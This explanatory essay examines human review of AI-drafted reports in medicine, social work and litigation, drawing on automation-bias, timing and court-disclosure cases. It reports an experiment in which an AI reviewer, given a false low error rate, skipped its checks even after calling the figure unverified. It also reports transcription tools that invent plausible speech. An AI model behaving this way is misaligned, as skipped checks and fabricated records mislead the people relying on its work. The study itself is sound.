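Even if reviewers catch omissions and unsupported statements equally well, more omissions may get past them because drafts often contain more of them. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a study of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. A reviewer who caught half of each would leave 23 omissions and two or three unsupported statements. The imbalance was smaller in another evaluation that *OmitEHR* cites, where 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

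These counts depend heavily on what the person counting thinks a report should include. Nearly everyone would call an invented medicine an error, but two competent doctors can disagree about whether a note should mention that the patient felt well last month. Fox and colleagues describe a test in which the share of AI-written notes with something worth reporting rose from 28% to 96% when the researchers changed the review instructions. A professional signing a report can likewise notice that a fact is missing and decide, rightly or wrongly, that it did not belong there.

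Repetition can hide an omission as well. In the complete notes that Fox and colleagues prepared, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. A draft might leave a finding out of the examination section but mention it in the conclusion. A reviewer who remembers reading the finding may not notice that it is missing from the examination section. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people catch such omissions.

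### When the AI changes what the reader sees

A reader searching an image can also miss something in plain view. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to report it. The experiment didn't involve AI, but an AI's output could narrow a reader's attention in much the same way as the search for nodules did.

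Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested this with mammograms in a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. They read the images first without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious areas and gave each a score. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

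On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader finds) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone, but only five or six with the AI six weeks later. The images were therefore not simply too hard for the readers.

The readers' eyes also paused on slightly fewer places in these images, 0.44 per second with the AI compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". The pauses were also shorter with the AI, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, though apparently on a different set of images. AuntMinnie links the shorter pauses to the missed cancers, but Hall and *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that seems to describe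 the same study, link them to the cases where the AI had marked something harmless.

Reduced search can hardly explain the whole drop in cancers found, because the rate of pauses fell by about 6% while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. The pause rate is an average over the whole image, so attention to one spot could have fallen much more, and some readers may have skipped the cancer altogether. Others presumably looked at it and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. We can't tell from the averages how many readers did each.

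When the AI marked something harmless, however, readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. If they had simply followed the AI, they would have recalled more healthy women for further tests. On one normal mammogram with three AI marks, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The AI's marks had low scores, which may have made them easy to dismiss.

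Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. That would raise specificity and lower sensitivity whatever the AI showed. Everyone worked alone first, so the order of the rounds doesn't rule this out. The eye-tracking is some evidence against it, because the readers' gaze changed only in cases where the AI was wrong.

Radiologists do not always dismiss false marks so readily. They seem to correct the AI more often when its mistake is easy to recognise. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms caused by large harmless calcium deposits and 46% of those caused by tiny ones, but only 21% of those caused by benign masses (9 of 42).

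The AI can also direct a reader's attention to the right place. In a 2025 eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, covered in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, according to RSNA (2025), the radiology society that publishes *Radiology*. This shift in attention saves effort when the AI has found everything, but it is dangerous when the AI has missed something in the rest of the breast.

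### Suggested answers and drafted replies

Experience gives some protection against a wrong suggestion. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

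Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade for 80% of the images when the software's suggestion was right and for 20% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists scored 81% and 25%, and very experienced ones 82% and 46%. A department that checked its radiologists only on cases the software got right would have seen almost no difference between novices and experts.

Even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half of their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. But every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how the radiologists would have graded the same images alone. Some choices between neighbouring grades are also close, and a suggestion might reasonably decide them. An expert should be harder to persuade that a large tumour is absent.

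In a 2024 study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, cancer doctors answered simulated questions from patients, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. The edited replies were closer in length and content to the AI drafts than to the replies the doctors wrote themselves. TechTarget reports that the researchers saw possible benefits in this, because the drafts could educate patients better, but thought clinicians were still needed to add instructions.

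The similarity between the edited reply and the draft looks like anchoring, since much of what the reply would cover appears to have been settled before the doctor began. But the doctor may also have found the draft good enough, or left three friendly paragraphs in because deleting them takes effort. Similarity to the draft is not in itself an error. Still, the patient is worse off if a doctor writing unaided would have told them to come in today and the edited reply explains side effects at length without saying so, even if every sentence is true.

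### From test cases to a signed report

The AI in all of these experiments had a far higher error rate than a hospital should accept from its software. It was wrong in 4 of 18 drafts in the Biro study, 12 of 40 suggestions in the Dratsch study, and 28 of 60 mammograms in the Nottingham study. Researchers have good reason to do this, because if only one case in a hundred were wrong, each reader would need to go through hundreds of cases to see a handful of errors.

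The Nottingham results do not show whether AI helps or harms on balance. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, in which the detection rate rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support. The two findings are compatible, because screening can improve overall if the AI points out many cancers that readers would have overlooked, even if readers become worse at finding the few it misses. A woman whose cancer the AI misses may still be worse off than if it had not been used.

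It is less clear whether the high error rates make the measured catch rates too high or too low. Readers who keep seeing the AI make mistakes ought to become suspicious of it, so readers at work, who see fewer mistakes, might catch a smaller share of them. But people in a simulation know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, so they may check less carefully than they would at work. The Nottingham readers also had little experience with AI, and all of them used one company's product. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and that it does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right to me about the size, but I find it harder to doubt that the effect exists, since it appears with different tasks and different kinds of AI output.

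How the AI's answer reaches the doctor may matter as much as its accuracy. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access mostly failed to benefit from good advice, which is the opposite of following a machine blindly. A doctor using a chatbot has to ask for its answer and then act on it, whereas an answer in a drafted report stays there unless she removes it.

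An outline on a mammogram or a suggested grade also contains much less than a full draft. The Nottingham tool left the missed cancers unmarked, and the readers had to decide what that meant. A drafted report would include the words "no suspicious mass." This might make the error harder to catch, because the reader receives a finished conclusion in the language she would have used herself. It might also help, because she can check a definite claim against the image. Which effect is stronger could well depend on whether she reads the draft before or after she looks at the image.

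## How much time a real check takes

A radiologist needs time to look at the image, whether she reads the AI draft before or after. The draft saves her the time of writing the report, but she loses some of that time with every statement she traces back to the source material. If she checks every statement, the draft may save her no time.

### When checking costs more than writing

In an invented example, a social worker has to write a parenting assessment from a thick case file. The example leaves out her visits to the family, which take the same time with or without AI. Without AI, she needs four hours to read the file and six to write the assessment. An AI draft takes 20 minutes to read and contains 150 statements that she can check against the file, such as dates, events and quotations. She needs two minutes per statement to find the right passage and compare the two. Ten statements are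 wrong, and each takes five minutes to fix.

| Minutes spent on | Writing by hand | Draft, tracing every statement | Draft, tracing every statement and reading the file for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Writing | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading the draft | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tracing 150 statements | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Fixing 10 errors | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **600** | **370** | **610** |

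If she traces every statement in the draft, she still saves almost four hours. But to find anything the draft leaves out, she also has to read the file, and the full check then takes ten minutes longer than writing the assessment herself.

The four hours of reading are in both totals, so they cancel out. Using an AI draft and checking it fully saves time only if *nt* < *W* − *r* − *x*, where *n* is the number of statements, *t* the minutes needed to trace each one, *W* the writing time, *r* the time to read the draft and *x* the time to fix it. Here the break-even point is just over 1.9 minutes per statement. At one minute each, the saving would be 140 minutes, and a social worker who has just read the file may well be that fast. A draft saves less time for a chest X-ray, because the radiologist has to search the whole image either way and only avoids the dictation.

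Estimates of the time saved by AI drafting can easily leave out the checking. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that typing the final versions of 248 AI-drafted notes by hand would have taken about 17.4 hours, and that reading the drafts for review and correction would take 3.1. The reading time comes to 45 seconds per note, enough to read it once at a normal pace but not to compare it with anything. In simulations covered by *For the record*, a review of AI scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. The notes differed, so the comparison is rough, but that is slightly longer than typing one of the emergency notes would have taken.

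Review can be worth the time it takes. O'Kane and colleagues also cite a study of notes made by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

For longer work, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's attempt at it. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can therefore be at most 3.7 times faster, even with instant, perfect drafts. Graders preferred the drafts of GPT-5, a model from 2025, to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert had to redo all the others from scratch, the average task would take about 360 minutes including review, a saving of 11%. Drafts from newer models should need redoing less often, but that would not shorten the 109-minute review.

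### How long a careful reviewer should check

Lijo, an independent researcher, also models how long a reviewer should spend on a draft, treating checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

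In the model, a draft has at most one error that matters, and fixing it leaves the draft sound. The reviewer decides beforehand how long to check, based on her estimate of how often the drafts are wrong, and does not stop early if she finds something. She chooses the checking time that minimizes the expected total minutes, including the time somebody later spends dealing with an error she missed.

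Suppose that a share *q* of drafts are wrong, that fixing an error during review costs *R* minutes, and that a missed error costs *c* minutes later. The first minute of checking has a chance of roughly *q*/κ of finding an error, and finding one saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if *q* is above a threshold:

*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

When the share of wrong drafts, *q*, is above the threshold *q*†, the best checking time is κ ln(*q*/*q*†). In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If 1% are wrong, she should spend less than one minute.

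The invented radiology department kept its catch rate of 60% as the software improved. A reviewer who followed Lijo's model would instead catch about 92% of wrong drafts when one in ten is wrong, but only 15% when one in a hundred is. In both cases 0.85% of reports go out wrong, and that rate does not improve until the drafts are so good that she should stop checking them. Her catch rate falls because she uses the better drafts to save time, so a low catch rate is not always a sign of carelessness.

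Whether a check is worth the time depends on whose time the reviewer counts. The ten hours lost to a missed error may be the patient's or the next doctor's. If the reviewer counts only one of those hours, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 0.85% to 10%, and she has no reason of her own to check software that is wrong 5% of the time. Pressure to finish more reports would also discourage her from checking.

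Lijo derives four predictions about anyone who checks a draft:

- Checking time should fall with the logarithm of the error rate, so that each tenfold improvement in the drafts saves the same number of minutes, as long as checking is still worthwhile.
- A careful reviewer's final error rate should stay the same when the drafts improve, again as long as checking is worthwhile.
- Drafts that are easier to verify, for example because they come with sources, should reduce both missed errors and total time.
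- A reviewer who trusts the software too much should be faster and worse.

With Lijo's numbers, a reviewer who thinks the software is ten times more reliable than it is would appear to save about 12 minutes per draft. But including the time somebody would spend dealing with the extra errors, her review would take 33.5 minutes longer than that of a reviewer who knew the true rate. This holds if more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong. Trusting the software ten times too little would add only about 7 minutes.

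The exact formulas depend on the assumed search curve. When Lijo tried two other curves, the logarithmic rule failed, but the over-trusting reviewer was still never slower or more accurate. A long expert report can also contain many errors, which the model does not allow for.

Lijo has not tested the second and third predictions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives some support to the third, although its reviewers checked court cases rather than AI drafts. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. With an AI checking aid, reviewers spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement and were 6% more accurate, so a faster check is not necessarily less accurate.

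### An experiment with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested the other two predictions on Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. The model reviewed short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or another company's figure. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every line.

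The AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one and 48% with three. It caught all of them only with nine lookups, when it checked everything. A random lookup would have landed on the faulty line about 15% of the time, so the reviewer was fairly good at choosing where to look first. Each lookup after the first added only eight or nine percentage points on average.

In a second experiment, the AI reviewer chose how much to check. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, and it was told how often the drafts were wrong. Checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. On average, the AI reviewer checked more as the stated rate rose, as the model predicts, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either no lines or all nine.

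Lijo then told the AI reviewer that 3% of the drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it always checked and no errors got through. An added instruction to treat claims about the drafts' track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

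It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed errors only in places where it had not looked. Human reviewers seem to differ, since some of the mammogram readers in the previous section probably looked at a cancer and dismissed it. Lijo states that the experiment is not direct evidence about people, who also get tired and seldom know either the error rate or the consequences of a mistake.

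### What the timing studies measured

Most studies of people measure the time spent on the whole report, so their results do not separate checking from typing. The largest, Northwestern University's *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), covered 23,960 X-rays. Reports took an average of 189.2 seconds without a draft and 159.8 seconds with one. Reporting times showed no clear change over the same period in a control group of radiologists who did not use the drafts. Colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had involved AI and found no significant difference in accuracy.

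The 29 seconds saved could have come from dictation, from looking at the image, or from both. The radiologists clearly read many of the drafts, because their edits amounted to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest report and 63% for other parts of the body. But the peer review compared only 400 AI-assisted reports with 400 others, so a simple comparison would probably have missed a rise in seriously wrong reports from 5% to 7.5%. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the 11,980 AI-assisted reports and 16 of those written without AI, but such corrections cover only the errors that somebody noticed. The study was also not randomised, so radiologists may have chosen to use the drafts on easier images.

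*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, after a four-week break, reported the same images with it. The software suggested findings and put the ones the radiologists accepted into a report. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the software classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds.

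The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases, so they were not accepting everything, but they added a finding in only 3.1%. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have searched less for what it had missed. Sridharan and colleagues did not assess accuracy, so we can't tell which. The exact size of the time saving is also doubtful, because the times without AI seem to have been recorded in whole minutes and by a different computer system.

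Other radiologists have also saved time mainly on images the AI called normal. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from November 2026, covers a study of 18,680 chest X-rays. Reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds where the AI found nothing, but stayed at about 18.5 seconds where there were findings. Reading these images faster is sensible if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, as in the case of the man with the cough, the radiologist has cut short the only search that could have found the nodule.

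A September 2026 study of CT scans is even weaker evidence of how long checking takes. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that the average time to interpret a scan and prepare the report halved from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes with an AI made largely by the chip company NVIDIA. But only two radiologists took part, with ten scans, and each had read every scan without AI shortly before reading it again with the AI's report. The second reading was bound to be quicker because they already knew what was on the scan. The researchers acknowledge this problem and call the study preliminary.

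Time savings also differ between people. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one of three radiologists wrote reports 27% faster with AI drafts, while another was 9% slower, though that slowdown could easily be due to chance. The overall saving of 8% was not statistically significant either.

For messages to patients, it is unclear even whether AI drafts save time or add to it. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, and counted what a clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into the reply. They estimate that the best models would reduce this editing by only 25–26%, and that a colleague's reply, used as a draft, would reduce it by 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians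 rather than mistakes by the AI.

Some edits matter a great deal, though. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of the research, describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried by constant nausea. The AI's draft said the medicine might require some changes to her diet. The doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant. About 2% of the untuned models' drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies.

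Dartmouth says that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if doctors edit less than 30% of it. But the researchers have not yet timed any editing. They also measured the changes needed to turn a draft into the doctor's own reply, and a doctor who starts from a draft may make fewer.

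### Minimum times and daily caps

A regulator could require a minimum time for each review, but these studies are little help in choosing one. Reading a chest X-ray without AI took about 15 seconds on average in the study of 18,680 images and two minutes in Singapore, presumably in part because the two studies timed different things. A minimum of 30 seconds would have ruled out many ordinary readings in the first study. A reviewer can also meet any minimum by leaving the draft open while she answers her email. A time log is therefore more useful for deciding which reviews to audit than for proving that a review took place.

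A daily cap gives the reviewer more freedom, because she can use time saved on easy cases for harder ones. In the United States, screeners in cytology laboratories check microscope slides of cells, such as Pap smears, for signs of cancer, and they have worked under a daily cap since the 1990s. They may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

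The cap followed a 1987 newspaper report that women had been harmed by missed abnormalities and that some screeners had examined about 200 slides a day or more. Birdsong (2012), a pathologist who presented the history to a federal advisory committee, says that no robust data supported the number but that a limit was clearly necessary. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists very different limits for other countries, with 32 slides a day in the UK, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada. It also cites the American Society of Cytopathology's advice to average fewer than 70.

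Regulators then had to adapt the cap to machines that select the parts of a slide for a screener to examine. The FDA initially allowed up to 200 slides a day with the first such device, approved in 2003, and 170 with another five years later, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. It later clarified how laboratories should count slides. Under the method in FDA (2016), a slide counts as half if the screener examines only the selected parts, and as one if she examines the whole slide without the machine's selection. If she examines the selected parts and then the whole slide, it counts as one and a half, or 7.2 minutes. A screener who had to do this for a quarter of her slides could examine 133 a day.

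A full check with the machine's help therefore counts as more work than a full check without it. Hospitals that buy drafting software usually hope it will mean less work. If they applied the same principle, they would give more time to a radiologist who read the draft and then searched the whole image than to one who reported the image from scratch, at least until they had shown that she needed less.

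The 100 slides are a ceiling and not a target. A supervisor sets each screener's own limit based on that screener's performance and reassesses it every six months (Gagnon, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, 2012). New York requires reassessment at least every three months during a screener's first year with a semi-automated device (Wadsworth Center, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). These personal limits are probably the best part of the system to copy, because they depend on how well someone works at a given speed.

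A cap suits work made up of many similar cases, such as chest X-rays. It would do little for a surveyor who signs two court reports a month, or for a regulatory writer whose next summary may cover 2,000 pages or 20,000. For them, it makes more sense to estimate each report's checking time from the length of the source material and the number of statements, and to include that time in the fee or schedule.

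### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

A very short review time can show that nobody reviewed a case individually, though a long one doesn't prove that somebody did. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied claims. Software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes.

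Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software was a simple tool for matching codes and not AI, that it applied to common, low-cost procedures, and that it helped pay doctors faster. It also said that the review happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Patients could still be left with the bill, however. If a mismatch between two codes is enough to settle a claim, a doctor adds little by looking at it for longer. But in that case, it is misleading to present the denial as a doctor's judgement.

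Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their plans had promised them a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

Several states have since passed laws on how insurers use such software. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so a doctor who spent ten seconds on each file could still claim to have complied.

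## Access to the source material behind the draft

A reviewer with plenty of time still needs something to compare the draft with. If she has only the draft, she can check that the dates are in order, that no two paragraphs contradict each other, and that the conclusion follows from the findings. Her general knowledge helps a little, since a doctor would question an impossible dose. But she will miss most false statements. In the Takeda draft that confused two onset times, for example, either time would have looked plausible.

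Suppose an AI-drafted parenting assessment includes the sentence "The mother missed three of her eight contact sessions in May." How much the social worker can find out about those supervised visits depends on which source material she can read.

| What she can read | What she learns about the three sessions | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The draft only | The sentence fits the rest of the assessment | Whether it is true |
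| The passages the draft cites | The contact log marks three sessions "did not take place" and gives no reason | Evidence elsewhere in the file |
| The full case file | A health visitor noted that the mother arrived on one of those days and found the centre closed | Documents that never reached the file |
| The documents the AI filtered out, and its instructions | The centre's emails mention closures for staff sickness. The AI left them out because its instructions asked for "concerns about the mother's commitment" | Anything that nobody wrote down |

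Access to the excluded documents matters when software has chosen what goes into the file. If it picks 400 of a council's 3,000 documents, a social worker who reads all 400 can honestly believe that she has read everything. The cytology devices that select parts of a slide create the same problem, but a screener can put the whole slide back under the microscope.

### Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon

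A US court has ruled on whether an expert's opponents may see how AI selected her documents. In 2021, the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell and other companies for allegedly failing to prepare a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for floods and severe storms. Its expert is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. According to ACEDS's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), her task was to address what Shell knew about such risks and when.

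Oreskes's research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the documents the companies had handed over. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) quotes her testimony that she used "AI as a sieve". The foundation says she then read every document the AI found, and that AI generated nothing in her report. The case therefore concerns selecting documents rather than drafting, but drafting software that chooses its own documents makes the same kind of selection.

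The companies wanted the instructions (prompts) Kaurov had given the model. He had declared that he used prompts and outputs interactively and did not keep a complete log, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026). In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first such order by a federal court.

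The foundation raised several objections:

- It argued that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Farrish replied that an expert's methodology is open to discovery, and that narrowing down the documents was part of hers.
- The two sides had agreed to keep experts' notes and drafts private, and the foundation said that prompts were notes. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports Farrish's answer that such an agreement "must be quite clear". This one did not mention AI.
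- It said that it had nothing left to produce, because Oreskes had used only "search terms", which it had already handed over. But Kaurov's own declaration used the word "prompt", so Farrish thought the companies had good reason for doubt.
- It also argued that the companies had asked by email and never served a formal request. In June, ACEDS thought this objection the likeliest to succeed.

In November 2026 the district judge, Vernon Oliver, rejected all the foundation's objections and upheld the order. He added a ground of his own, that prompts used to decide which documents an expert reviews are part of "the basis" for her opinions. Federal rules require an expert's report to disclose that basis. The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply. Under Farrish's order, it can do so by stating, after a diligent search, that it has nothing more, but it risks sanctions if that proves untrue.

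The argument about search terms matters most for a reviewer. A keyword search for "sea level" returns every document that contains those words, and anyone can repeat it. A language model instead receives an instruction containing the words, such as "decide whether this document discusses sea-level rise", and classifies each document by its apparent meaning. Whether it selects a memo about high tides at the tank farm might depend on how Kaurov phrased the instruction. Nobody can repeat the selection from the terms alone, and ACEDS points out that the foundation had disclosed the terms but not the instruction or how Kaurov refined it between runs.

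If Oreskes did read every selected document, she could judge those documents properly, but not the ones the filter had excluded. Experts have long been in a similar position when lawyers choose their documents, and lawyers do not usually log their reasons for leaving something out. The ruling does not show that the filter excluded anything important or that her opinions are wrong, and other courts need not follow it.

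Prompts can reveal things that comparing a report with its sources would not. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes an expert who used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The prompt in the title suggests that the expert had the conclusion before the analysis. A reader could confirm every fact in such a report and still not know that the AI had searched only for facts that supported one side.

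In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed an AI system to do and what it did. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), the memo creates no new duty to keep records, but it mentions "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs. A law firm or hospital may have good reasons to want this arrangement for confidential documents, but it can still keep a log on its own computers.

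### Testing a filter by sampling what it excluded

Losing the prompts doesn't prevent anyone from measuring what a filter missed, as long as the full set of documents and the list of selected ones survive. The expert draws a random sample from the excluded documents, reads them and counts the relevant ones. If there are *N* excluded documents and *k* of the *n* in the sample are relevant, then:

estimated number of relevant documents lost = *N* × *k*/*n*

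If *F* of the selected documents are relevant, the filter's recall (the share of all relevant documents it found) is roughly *F*/(*F* + *Nk*/*n*).

In a hypothetical case, the AI selects 4,000 of 100,000 documents, and the expert finds that 3,000 of them are relevant. She then reads a random 1,000 of the 96,000 excluded documents and finds 5 relevant ones. The AI therefore missed an estimated 96,000 × 5/1,000 = 480 relevant documents, so its recall, the share of all relevant documents it selected, was about 86%. This estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only 5 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,120 missed documents, which corresponds to recall between 73% and 95%.

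The filter may have lost relevant documents even if a sample of the excluded ones contains none. If a share *p* of the excluded documents are relevant, the chance of drawing *n* documents and finding no relevant ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). If a sample of 1,000 contains no relevant documents, the limit is 0.3%, or 288 lost documents, and the filter found at least 91% of the relevant ones. If an expert checks only 100 and finds none, the limit is 3%, or 2,880 documents, and the filter may have missed almost half of the relevant ones.

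The formula counts all relevant documents equally, but a lawsuit can depend on one letter. If that letter is among the 96,000 excluded documents, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. The expert would do better to search for it directly, with different keywords and in the files of the people most likely to have written it.

The reader who judges whether the sampled documents are relevant may be inclined to agree with the AI if they know it rejected them. Mixing the sample with selected documents, without telling the reader which are which, would reduce this bias. The reader should also note which side each document helps. If the relevant documents the AI rejected mostly help the defendant and the ones it selected mostly help the plaintiff, the filter has skewed the evidence even if its recall is high.

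At a minute per document, reviewing a sample of 1,000 takes about 17 hours, compared with 1,600 hours for everything the filter excluded. A sample that size is worth reviewing in a large lawsuit, but hardly in a parenting assessment, where the social worker may as well read the whole file.

Filters without AI can do very badly on this test. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied lawyers who searched about 40,000 documents by keyword for a corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but sampling suggested they had found around 20%. An AI filter that finds 86% may be much better than the search it replaces.

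Courts do not always let the other side demand such a test. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, a federal court in California turned down plaintiffs who wanted error rates and "elusion" estimates (the share of excluded documents that are relevant) for LinkedIn's AI document review. According to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), the court required evidence of a specific deficiency first. This requirement is difficult for plaintiffs to meet because they often need a sample to find a deficiency.

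The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, however, because LinkedIn was choosing which of its own documents to hand over, while Oreskes's team was choosing the evidence for an expert opinion. WilmerHale suggests that parties who want such figures should agree on them before discovery begins. An expert can sample her own filter before she signs without an agreement or a court order.

### Recordings that no longer exist

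A social worker may be unable to check a note properly because the software has deleted the recording behind it. AI transcription tools turn her conversation with a parent into a transcript or summary, which she may later use in an assessment for the family court. According to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited by the UK charity CARE (2026), 85 local authorities use such tools in social care. Court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because of these tools, according to an April 2026 lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026).

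*Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE that AI transcription tools threaten the fairness of family proceedings. JUSTICE's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, argues that where the sound is poor or there is a long silence, some tools use a language model to fill the gap with what was probably said, which makes the text more plausible but fabrication more likely. Some tools also delete the audio within 30 days by default. English courts are supposed to finish care cases within 26 weeks, so the recording can easily be gone before a parent disputes the note.

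Lefley cites an example from the Ada Lovelace Institute's research, in which an AI summary wrongly stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. In a care case, such a sentence could help persuade a court that a child is at risk. If the parent denies saying it, the court has no recording to check. A parent who did say it could also deny it, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise. This problem is known as the "liar's dividend".

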